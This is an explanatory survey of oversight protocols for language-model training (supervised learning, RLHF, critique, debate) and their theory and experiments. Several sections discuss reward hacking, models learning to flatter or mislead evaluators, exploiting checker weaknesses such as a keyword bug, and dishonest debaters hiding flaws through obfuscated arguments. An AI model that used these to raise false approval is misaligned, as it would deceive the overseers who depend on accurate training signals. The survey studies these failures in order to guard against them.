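# Supervised learning, preference feedback, critique and debate as oversight protocols

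## What the evaluator sees before giving reward

The first stage of training a language model, pretraining, teaches it to continue text from the internet, which is not the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has only been pretrained. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush and then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

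Later training turns such a model into an assistant. This requires a training signal, which is a target text or a number attached to a particular output. The learning algorithm uses this signal to compute how to adjust the model. In the game of Go, the rules determine the number. For a thousand lines of code or a summary of a long report, someone usually has to read and judge the output, and they can make mistakes.

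An oversight protocol specifies who produces what, what the evaluator gets to look at, and how the verdict becomes a training signal. The evaluator is the person or model that supplies the label or verdict, called the "judge" in papers on debate. The view is everything the evaluator can see when it decides the label or reward. Much of the difference between protocols, both those in use and those under study, is in how much the view contains.

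### Where the signal comes from

In supervised learning, the evaluator writes the answer and the model learns to reproduce it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors and collected their written answers to about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 then learned to predict those answers one token at a time. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually score the model only on how well it predicts the answer, not the question. The method is limited to answers that the contractors can write themselves.

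In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead tries out answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In preference-based RL, the reward comes from an evaluator's comparisons or ratings. When the evaluators are human, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for teaching behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to train the backflip.

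Even at a few seconds per verdict, people cannot score everything a model produces during training. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the evaluator would prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

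P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 2*, give an example of such a choice. An annotator compares two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One describes how molecules in the air scatter short wavelengths, and the other says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first.

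For InstructGPT, labellers ranked outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Every preference reward during reinforcement learning came from a model that predicted what the labellers would have preferred. Their preferences were also an imperfect guide to correctness because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer in a preference pair is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

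The evaluator can also be an AI model. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced all human labels for harmful output with the judgements of a model that consulted a list of written principles. People call this variant RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Much of its appeal is the lower price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. The added bias is a concern because a model can learn to exploit it, whereas noise tends to average out over many labels.

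### The common form

Supervised learning, preference feedback, critique and debate all follow the same form. Given a question, models make zero or more moves, where a move is one contribution to what the evaluator sees (the view), such as an answer, a critique or a rebuttal. The evaluator gives a verdict based on the view, and a fixed rule converts the verdict into a reward.

Suppose the task is to write a program that counts the days between two dates. In supervised learning, the evaluator sees only that request and writes the program herself. In plain preference-based RL, she sees the request and the model's program, which looks tidy, and she approves it. Now suppose a critic, a model that comments on the answer before her verdict, points out that the program ignores leap years and suggests testing it on 28 February to 1 March 2024. She runs that one case, gets one day instead of the correct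 two, and changes her mind. In a longer exchange, the proposer, the model that gave the answer, could reply that the request only covers dates in 2023. If she can confirm this, the program was fine after all.

| Regime | What the models contribute | The view | What the verdict becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Nothing | The question | A target answer to copy |
| Preference-based RL | An answer, or several to compare | The question and the answers | A reward for the answer |
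| Critique | An answer and a comment on it | The question, the answer and the critique | A reward for the answer, sometimes one for the critic |
| Debate | An answer and a series of arguments | The question and the whole exchange | A reward for each debater |

Supervised learning fits a little awkwardly, since its "verdict" is an answer and not a judgement of one. The other rows are more natural.

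This ordering has appeared before. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked demonstration, judged answers, answers with flaws pointed out, and debate as levels of one hierarchy, from lowest to highest, and matched such levels to complexity classes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debate training as a generalisation of RLHF in which a multi-turn exchange with an interactive judge replaces a single turn scored by a reward model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ranked their protocols for labelling rewards. At the lowest level, the evaluator sees only the answer. At the next, the evaluator also hears the proposer defend it, and the highest level adds a critic.

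That middle protocol is a form of consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody argues back. Counting moves is not enough, because a consultancy transcript can be as long as a debate transcript while every line comes from the same side.

The evaluator's view can leave out some of what the models produced. In the debate protocol from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), both players reason in private before they speak, and the judge reads only the visible part. The view also excludes anything that happens after the evaluator sets the reward. If the date program miscounts somebody's holiday next February, that error can't affect the training signal unless someone collects a new label.

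### Correct answers and convincing ones

A model rewarded for approval can win more of it by being right more often or by persuasion, which here means raising approval without raising correctness, whatever the model's motives. BlueDot Impact, which teaches a course on AI alignment, notes that models can come to mislead or flatter people purely as a result of training, since evaluators find it hard to tell "agrees with me" from "is correct".

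A toy calculation makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose questions have right answers and the evaluator says yes or no. Let a be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Let t be the true approval rate, the share of correct answers that the evaluator approves, and f the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

expected approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f

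Some made-up but plausible values are a = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.4. Correct answers then contribute 0.54 to the approval rate and wrong ones 0.16, so the evaluator approves 70% of the answers it sees.

If training raises accuracy by five points, to 0.65, approval rises by 2.5 points, because each answer that changes from wrong to right goes from a 40% chance of approval to a 90% chance. If training instead makes the model's wrong answers more convincing and f rises by ten points, to 0.5, approval rises by 4 points, to 74%, with no change in accuracy. Someone who saw only the reward could reasonably conclude that accuracy had risen by eight points, since that would also have produced 74% approval.

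In general, a rise of Δa in accuracy adds (t − f)·Δa to approval, and a rise of Δf in false approval adds (1 − a)·Δf. If Δa and Δf stand for what the same amount of training could achieve in each direction, persuasion pays more when

(1 − a)·Δf > (t − f)·Δa

With the numbers above, one point of accuracy is worth as much as 1.25 points of false approval. This figure depends heavily on how hard the questions are. It rises to 5 points for a model that is right nine times in ten, because such a model has few wrong answers to make convincing, and falls to 0.625 points for a model that is right one time in five. So the incentive to persuade is strongest on hard questions, where people most want help with judging.

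The condition also reinforces itself. If f rises to 0.8, the gap between t and f shrinks to 0.1, and a quarter-point increase in false approval then raises reward as much as a full-point increase in accuracy. When f reaches t, being right earns no extra reward.

If a critic lowers f from 0.4 to 0.2, approval tracks correctness better, and each point of accuracy raises the model's reward by 0.7 points instead of 0.5. Each point of false approval still raises the reward by 0.4 points, because that figure depends only on a. Lowering f at the start of training does not necessarily make it hard to raise again, so whether f stays low during training is an empirical question.

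The formal model leaves out that approval can also rise through t, when the AI explains its correct answers more clearly. This also counts as persuasion under the definition above, but it is not a concern.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) uses the same expression for expected reward, written in terms of error rates, to analyse reinforcement learning with imperfect checkers. The outcome depends on the difference t − f, known in statistics as Youden's index. When it is positive, the model drifts towards correct answers, and the checker's errors mostly just slow it down. When it is zero, the model drifts towards neither correct nor wrong answers, and when it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

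The result suggesting that f = 0.5 is safe assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Real evaluators have particular weaknesses, and training favours the wrong answers that exploit them. Because f is an average over the wrong answers the model currently gives, it can rise even if the evaluator doesn't change.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) concluded that the kind of error an automatic checker makes matters more than its error rate. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against about 76% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model could learn to get reward by using the keyword, whereas random mistakes gave it no pattern to exploit.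 This is also a reason to worry more about false approvals than about false rejections. As Elasky and colleagues point out, a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer, while a false approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Both t and f depend on the evaluator as well as on what the evaluator sees. Two evaluators can read the same transcript and have different error rates, as people and weaker AI judges did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, accordingly lists good human input among its assumptions. Human verdicts, real or simulated, have to reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that come up, which in the toy model means that t has to stay well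 above f.

### What the view leaves open

Even with the view and the evaluator fixed, a protocol has settings that change what the models learn.

One factor is how the debaters are rewarded. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer receives r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. This rewards the critic for exposing a wrong answer, but just as much for talking the judge out of a correct one, which lowers t. If t falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in the toy model, with f still at 0.4, each point of accuracy raises the proposer's approval by only 0.2 points. A developer could keep the same transcript format and reward the critic for correct verdicts instead, but that requires knowing which verdicts are correct, and a developer who knew that would have little need for a judge.

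How hard training pushes each model also matters. Thousands of training steps are much more likely to find weaknesses in the evaluator than picking the best of a few sampled answers. The typical failure is reward hacking, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. The standard safeguard, which Lambert describes in detail, is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. A developer may train only the proposer or both the proposer and the critic, and the two choices can produce quite different transcripts for the same judge.

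Finally, protocols differ in whether the evaluator keeps learning during training. Kenton and colleagues froze their judge. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the agent's latest behaviour and refitting the reward model to them, and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Ouyang and colleagues took an intermediate approach with InstructGPT. They note that the cycle can repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

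Refitting the reward model on fresh labels corrects its errors in predicting what the labellers want, but not the labellers' own errors. If they approve a wrong answer because it reads well, the refitted model will reward it too.

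## The 2018 table that put the regimes on one scale

Real evaluators make many kinds of mistakes, which makes it hard to say anything general about what a protocol can achieve. In the 2018 paper that proposed debate, Irving and colleagues initially set these mistakes aside. They replaced the human evaluator with a fast algorithm, H, which reads a statement and returns true or false. They then asked which questions each training method could settle if H never erred and the models had unlimited computing power. They presented their answers in a short table, which most later theory of debate builds on.

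### The rows

In the formulas below, q is the question and x, y and so on are moves. The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Moves | Formula | Complexity class | Training method paired with it in 2018 | Nearest regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning | Preference-based RL |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games | Critique |
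| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games | Debate of fixed length |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length | Debate |

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no questions that take a similar amount of some resource, such as time or memory. Time is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

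P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime. The table pairs P with supervised learning. With enough data, the model can match H, but it can exceed H only by smoothing out H's random errors.

NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a certain 600-digit number has a factor greater than 1 with fewer than 200 digits. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a factor on an ordinary computer, but anyone can check a proposed one by division. If a model supplies x, H can settle questions that it could not answer alone.

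With two moves, the debaters can address whether some program under 50 lines correctly counts the days between every pair of dates in this century. Alice supplies a program x, and her opponent, Bob, supplies a pair of dates y. H only has to run x on y and compare the result with a calendar. If x mishandles leap years, Bob can supply a pair of dates that exposes the error, so H doesn't have to find one. Questions of this form belong to the class Σ₂P ("sigma-two P"), and each further move goes up one level in the polynomial hierarchy.

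More moves help when an objection can itself be misleading. In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob counters with Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply reverses the verdict an evaluator would have reached without it.

The last row, PSPACE, contains every problem an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A small memory can support a very long computation, since a 100-bit counter can count to about 10³⁰. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE. So is simulating a deterministic physical system for exponentially many steps, if its state stays small enough to write down.

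Each row contains the ones before it, but no one has proved that each is strictly larger, because P versus NP is still open. If P equals NP, every row with a fixed number of moves collapses into the first, and H could in principle work out for itself whatever the models tell it. The scale therefore rests on the conjecture that the rows are distinct, which most complexity theorists expect to be true.

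### Why a long debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate the last row. Suppose Alice claims there are 12 primes up to 32, when there are actually 11. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Bob names a half where her count is false, and she then has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Half that Bob calls false |
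|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 5 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 2 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 27 |

After five choices by Bob, Alice's claim has narrowed to the statement that 27 is prime. The evaluator sees that 27 is 3 × 9, so Bob wins. The evaluator only had to check five small sums and one number.

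Alice would still have lost if she had put the extra prime somewhere else. Her halves must add up to the total she has already claimed, so if the total is false, at least one half is false too. If she had claimed the true total, 11, Bob would have had to call a true count false, and the debate would have ended on a single number that Alice was right about.

For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate takes n rounds. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ numbers, but the evaluator tests only one for primality.

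The general proof applies the same halving to an arbitrary computation. Suppose a machine can answer q using S bits of memory. It has roughly 2^S possible states, and if it ever returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so it must finish within about 2^S steps. Alice claims that it finishes with "yes". Then:

1. Alice writes down the complete state of the machine at the halfway point.
2. Bob says which half of the computation is false, the part from the start to her halfway state or the part from there to the end.
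3. They repeat this on the half he chose. After about S rounds a single step is left, and H checks whether the machine's rules really lead from the one state to the other.

If Alice's claim is true, she can report the true state every time and Bob will never find a false half. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever halfway state she reports, so Bob can always name a false half, and the last step fails the check. The transcript has about S messages of S bits each, which H can read in polynomial time.

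Debate can't go beyond PSPACE in this model either. An algorithm can find out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, and it only needs enough memory for one line at a time.

### What the analogy assumes

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The biggest idealisation is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To name the false half, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. Counting the primes up to 32 is easy, but for large n the fastest exact method the paper cites takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps.

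The theorem also needs optimal or nearly optimal play. Suppose Bob picks the false half 90% of the time. He makes no mistakes in the small five-round debate 59% of the time, but in a 100-round debate his chance is about 1 in 38,000. After one wrong choice, Alice can tell the truth for the rest of the debate and win. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal play will still be honest, but admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument". They also rely on the debaters being about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using the same model for both sides mostly solves this problem.

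The theorem also lets us choose a different H for each problem, built to apply exactly the right rules. The closest we can come with people is to give them instructions, and some of the rules are unnatural. For example, a debater has to lose if one of her points fails, however good the others sound, but an evaluator may well go on believing the others. In another example from the paper, two models argue about a proof thousands of pages long until the dispute comes down to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. Someone who has never heard of a free functor could in theory check that inference, but whether people can do this reliably is an empirical question.

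### Where persuasion gets in

Suppose q is "Does 8,051 have a factor other than 1 and itself?" If a model outputs 83, H does the division and accepts. H would accept only 83 or 97, however the model worded its answer. If q were about 8,053, which is prime, H would reject every number.

The NP row is sound, meaning that no move can make H accept a false claim. In the approval formula, f is therefore zero, and no amount of training can raise it, because there is no bad x to find. A model in this row can win more approval only by being right more often.

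A human evaluator reading an essay or a long program will accept some bad arguments x, so the formula ∃x H(q, x) is true for some false claims as well. Reinforcement learning searches for an x that H accepts. Soundness depends on the worst argument, whereas f is an average. Even if the evaluator accepts only one bad argument in a million, a search through a million independent bad arguments has a 63% chance of finding at least one that she accepts, and a search through five million has a 99% chance.

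A second move relaxes the requirement on the evaluator. She may accept a bad x when she sees it alone, as long as every bad x has some objection y that makes her reject it. This is the formal case for critique. But she must now also accept a good x whatever Bob says about it, or t falls. So she no longer has to see through every bad answer herself, but she does have to tell real flaws from spurious ones once someone has pointed to them.

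That second task may well be easier, but the table isn't evidence of this, since it assumes H is perfect at both. Irving and colleagues hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where this claim holds. One of their worries is that Alice could open with a falsehood the evaluator already believes. Bob's refutation might then depend on premises that both debaters accept but the evaluator doesn't.

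### Other proposals on the same scale

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) placed other training proposals on the scale. Hubinger says a proposal "accesses" a class if a polynomial-time human has some strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer all questions in that class correctly. He soon raised several entries in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. HCH is an idealised tree of people who answer questions by consulting further copies of the same arrangement. The revised list follows.

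| Class | Meaning | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Exponential time | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | "Yes" answers with proofs that take exponential time to check | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Anything an algorithm can decide at all | Amplification and market making with pointers to texts of any length |

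In amplification, a person answers a question by asking the model sub-questions, and the model learns to give the resulting answer directly. In recursive reward modelling, people use models they have already trained to help evaluate the next one. In market making, one model predicts what the evaluator will end up believing, and another is rewarded for arguments that change the prediction. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has no access to what was said afterwards.

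To reach EXP, the questions have to be about single memory cells, because an exponentially long computation can fill more memory than anyone could write down, and Alice could not state its halfway point. The question "which symbol is in cell 5,000 after step 80,000?" is short, and its answer depends on the answers to a few equally short questions about step 79,999. The person only has to know how one answer follows from the earlier ones, since the model is assumed to be optimal and can supply those earlier answers.

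Amplification has no opponent but ranks above plain debate by this measure, so adding moves is only one way to rank higher. The rankings are also lower bounds, so a better proof could raise any of them.

In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice, as an optimal model under these proposals would. Safety arguments about optimal models, on this view, don't cover anything people could build. Hubinger broadly agreed and replied that one then needs guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal. Another commenter pointed out that people can solve a small puzzle from an NP-complete family but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, not how large a problem people have the time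 and patience to solve.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

The gap between optimal and feasible play appeared in experiments with people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which became known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

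Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge, has any prime factors. It does, and a quick primality test shows this without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two statements must be false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors. If he could reliably tell which one was false, he could factor the number.

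The honest debater can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA case would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain why factors are hard to find but mistakes in a short proof are not. They had no such reply for the physics problems. The honest arguments there were also long, with around 30 statements before half the tree was complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single statement to favour the honest side at the end. That is probably too much to expect. Even if 30 independent statements are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only 74%.

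In the prime-counting debate, this is the case where Bob knows that 12 is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error. The evaluator makes no mistakes and a winning reply exists, but a false claim can still win because nobody can compute that reply. An exact H therefore isn't enough to keep f at zero when the debaters have realistic limits.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only when random checks would expose a wrong one, either because the argument is short or because only many errors could make its conclusion false. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with an evaluator who may use random numbers.

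### Writing everything out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice show all her work. In their simplest protocol for polynomial-time problems, she writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the evaluator checks it. Bob no longer needs special insight, because he can go through the steps himself. Honest play takes only slightly more work than the computation itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

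These debate protocols treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. For example, human raters would need to check only a fixed number of passages in a legal contract, however long it was. But one debater, Alice, has to produce a complete argument in steps that a person could check. This gives up the original attraction of debate, which was to reach conclusions whose full justification is too long to write down.

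They also allow for raters who disagree. Suppose the debaters are reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves one out because its method is flawed. She has to state what share of raters would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob objects, raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her figure. Because this process is noisy, she could also cheat by choosing a run of "random" outcomes that are each plausible but together very unlikely. To prevent this, both debaters contribute to every random number.

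In this version, whatever strategy the dishonest side uses, the evaluator accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 (t ≥ 0.6) and a false claim with probability at most 2/5 (f ≤ 0.4). Repeating the debate widens this margin, and the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time. The number of human judgements grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to small shifts in the raters' opinions.

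The same method, in which Alice writes out a computation and Bob points to one place in it, also lets the evaluator judge a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that the evaluator must inspect to reach the right verdict. The debaters are again unlimited. After an ordinary debate, Alice also writes out the evaluator's own reasoning as a circuit of m simple logic gates, with the value at each gate. Bob names a gate where her value is wrong. The evaluator reads the log₂ m bits of the gate's address, then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs.

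The questions that an evaluator can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. That class is PSPACE with a little extra help that depends only on the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits read at about 20 for a question a million bits long, which is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all of its bits. If the evaluator's reasoning took a trillion gates, the same method would require reading 43 bits.

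Because the evaluator reads so little, however, a single mistake can reverse the verdict. An evaluator with a 1% chance of misreading each bit would have a 35% chance of making at least one mistake in 43 bits.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Other researchers kept the recursive splitting and studied which arguments it can safely handle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

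Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and he can still hold that the whole argument is wrong because one of the ten must be false. Whichever subclaim Alice attacks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he is off by about one point. Alice gains only by showing where Bob is wrong, and she can't do that because her obfuscation hides the flaw from her too.

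A cautious Bob can use the same numbers against an honest argument that needs all ten subclaims to hold. Honest arguments therefore have to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Stability is measured by ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Ten subclaims that must all be true give ρ = 10. A majority vote in which two thirds of the evidence points one way gives ρ = 4, however many pieces of evidence there are. The protocol is built to reject unstable arguments in order to keep false conclusions out, so it also loses true conclusions that have no stable argument.

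With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this bound is only 1/256, which is a weak signal to train on. The theorem's first version defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and then joined as co-authors.

Two of them were lead authors on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its debates, Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random, with weights he computes from the structure of the argument.

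Suppose Alice claims that most published papers support some statistical assumption, and says two thirds of them do. If most in fact don't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. These make up at least a quarter of the papers she listed as supportive, so checking one of those at random exposes her at least 25% of the time. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the conclusion, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under these rules, he can object to the argument itself.

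With d levels, each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this minimum is 1 in 64, and 300 runs catch the false claim more than 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each split, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 statements. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, so Alice gains nothing from obfuscation. Barnes and Christiano had described the same condition in 2020, that an argument is safe to trust if random checking would expose it if it were false.

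Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does. In the newer protocol, honest play is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that the newer protocol can't be improved much. If the most stable way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, Bob and the evaluator together need on the order of ρ^d answers from the oracle under any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. For long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold, as in most mathematical proofs, such protocols therefore save nothing over checking every step.

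### Whether a second debater is needed

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time evaluator of any true statement in PSPACE, and almost never of a false one, if the evaluator asks enough random questions. This resembles consultancy with a good interrogator, and it covers the same class of problems as debate. But the proof needs a precise mathematical description of the computation, and the theorem fails when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. The halving argument for debate still works in that case, which is the main theoretical reason for having an opponent.

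Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, looked for cases where one prover is enough. They object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Other researchers had already proved that a single prover cannot replace debate in general. But one prover is enough when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. The evaluator can then rely on spot checks, because if more than 1% of the judgements the prover reports are false, 300 random checks will find a false one about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes, and that asking several people and taking the majority answer can often provide it.

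All these protocols treat human judgement as a function of the question alone. The oracle gives the same answer, or the same distribution of answers, no matter who is arguing for what, and that answer counts as correct by definition. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate lists as an open problem whether debate can still work if the oracle is wrong about some questions. Robustness helps with scattered errors in a computation agreed on beforehand. In a recursive debate, though, Alice writes the subclaims herself, and training could teach her to choose ones that people reliably get wrong.

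## Supervised learning: the evaluator answers before the model does

In supervised fine-tuning, the labeller finishes her work before training starts, and the model then adjusts its parameters to make her answers more probable. For a question q and an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

loss = −[log π(y₁ | q) + log π(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each next token. The model's own attempt at the question doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. It could be fluent, misleading or empty, and the target would stay the same, so training gives the model no reason to persuade anyone. In the toy model of approval there is no f to raise, because nobody approves anything. The 2018 table accordingly puts supervised learning in its lowest row, P, where the evaluator has to find the answer without help.

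The label is safe from the model, then, but it can still be wrong.

### What the model copies

Suppose labellers count the days between pairs of dates and get 10% of the answers wrong. If the errors are random typing mistakes, the most probable answer to each question is still the correct one, and a model that gives its most probable answer can be much more accurate than the labellers. If the errors all come from forgetting leap years, the labellers' answer is one day short whenever the period includes 29 February. The loss is then lowest when the model makes the same mistake, so a model that fits the labels well also gets about 10% of the answers wrong.

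Models learn habits of style in the same way. Labellers mostly write answers they feel sure of, so they sound confident. A model that learns this tone will also use it when it is guessing, and readers may well mistake the confidence for knowledge. However, the training loss limits how often the model uses such a habit. If 30% of the demonstrations open with "Research clearly shows", the loss is lowest when the model opens about 30% of its answers that way. Reinforcement learning against raters who like the phrase could push that rate much higher.

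When the labeller can't answer a question, such as one that asks for a proof she can't find, the model gets either no target or a bad one. Anything it does well on such questions must come from pretraining or from generalising beyond the questions she could answer. Researchers have measured how far a model can surpass its labeller by using a weaker model as the labeller.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

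Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
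3. They fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels instead, to see how well it could have done. This was the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one small experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a stronger vision model. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, a PGR of 0.42.

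The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions (from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap) |
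| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to continue the chatbot conversations (10–20 points) |

Burns and colleagues argue that the large model already knows a lot about the task from pretraining, and that the weak labels mainly have to show it which task to do. This explanation fits the language results better than the preference results. The poor performance on preferences is especially concerning because RLHF depends on reward models that predict preferences. The experiments also measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not test whether it would remain reliable once another model was trained against it.

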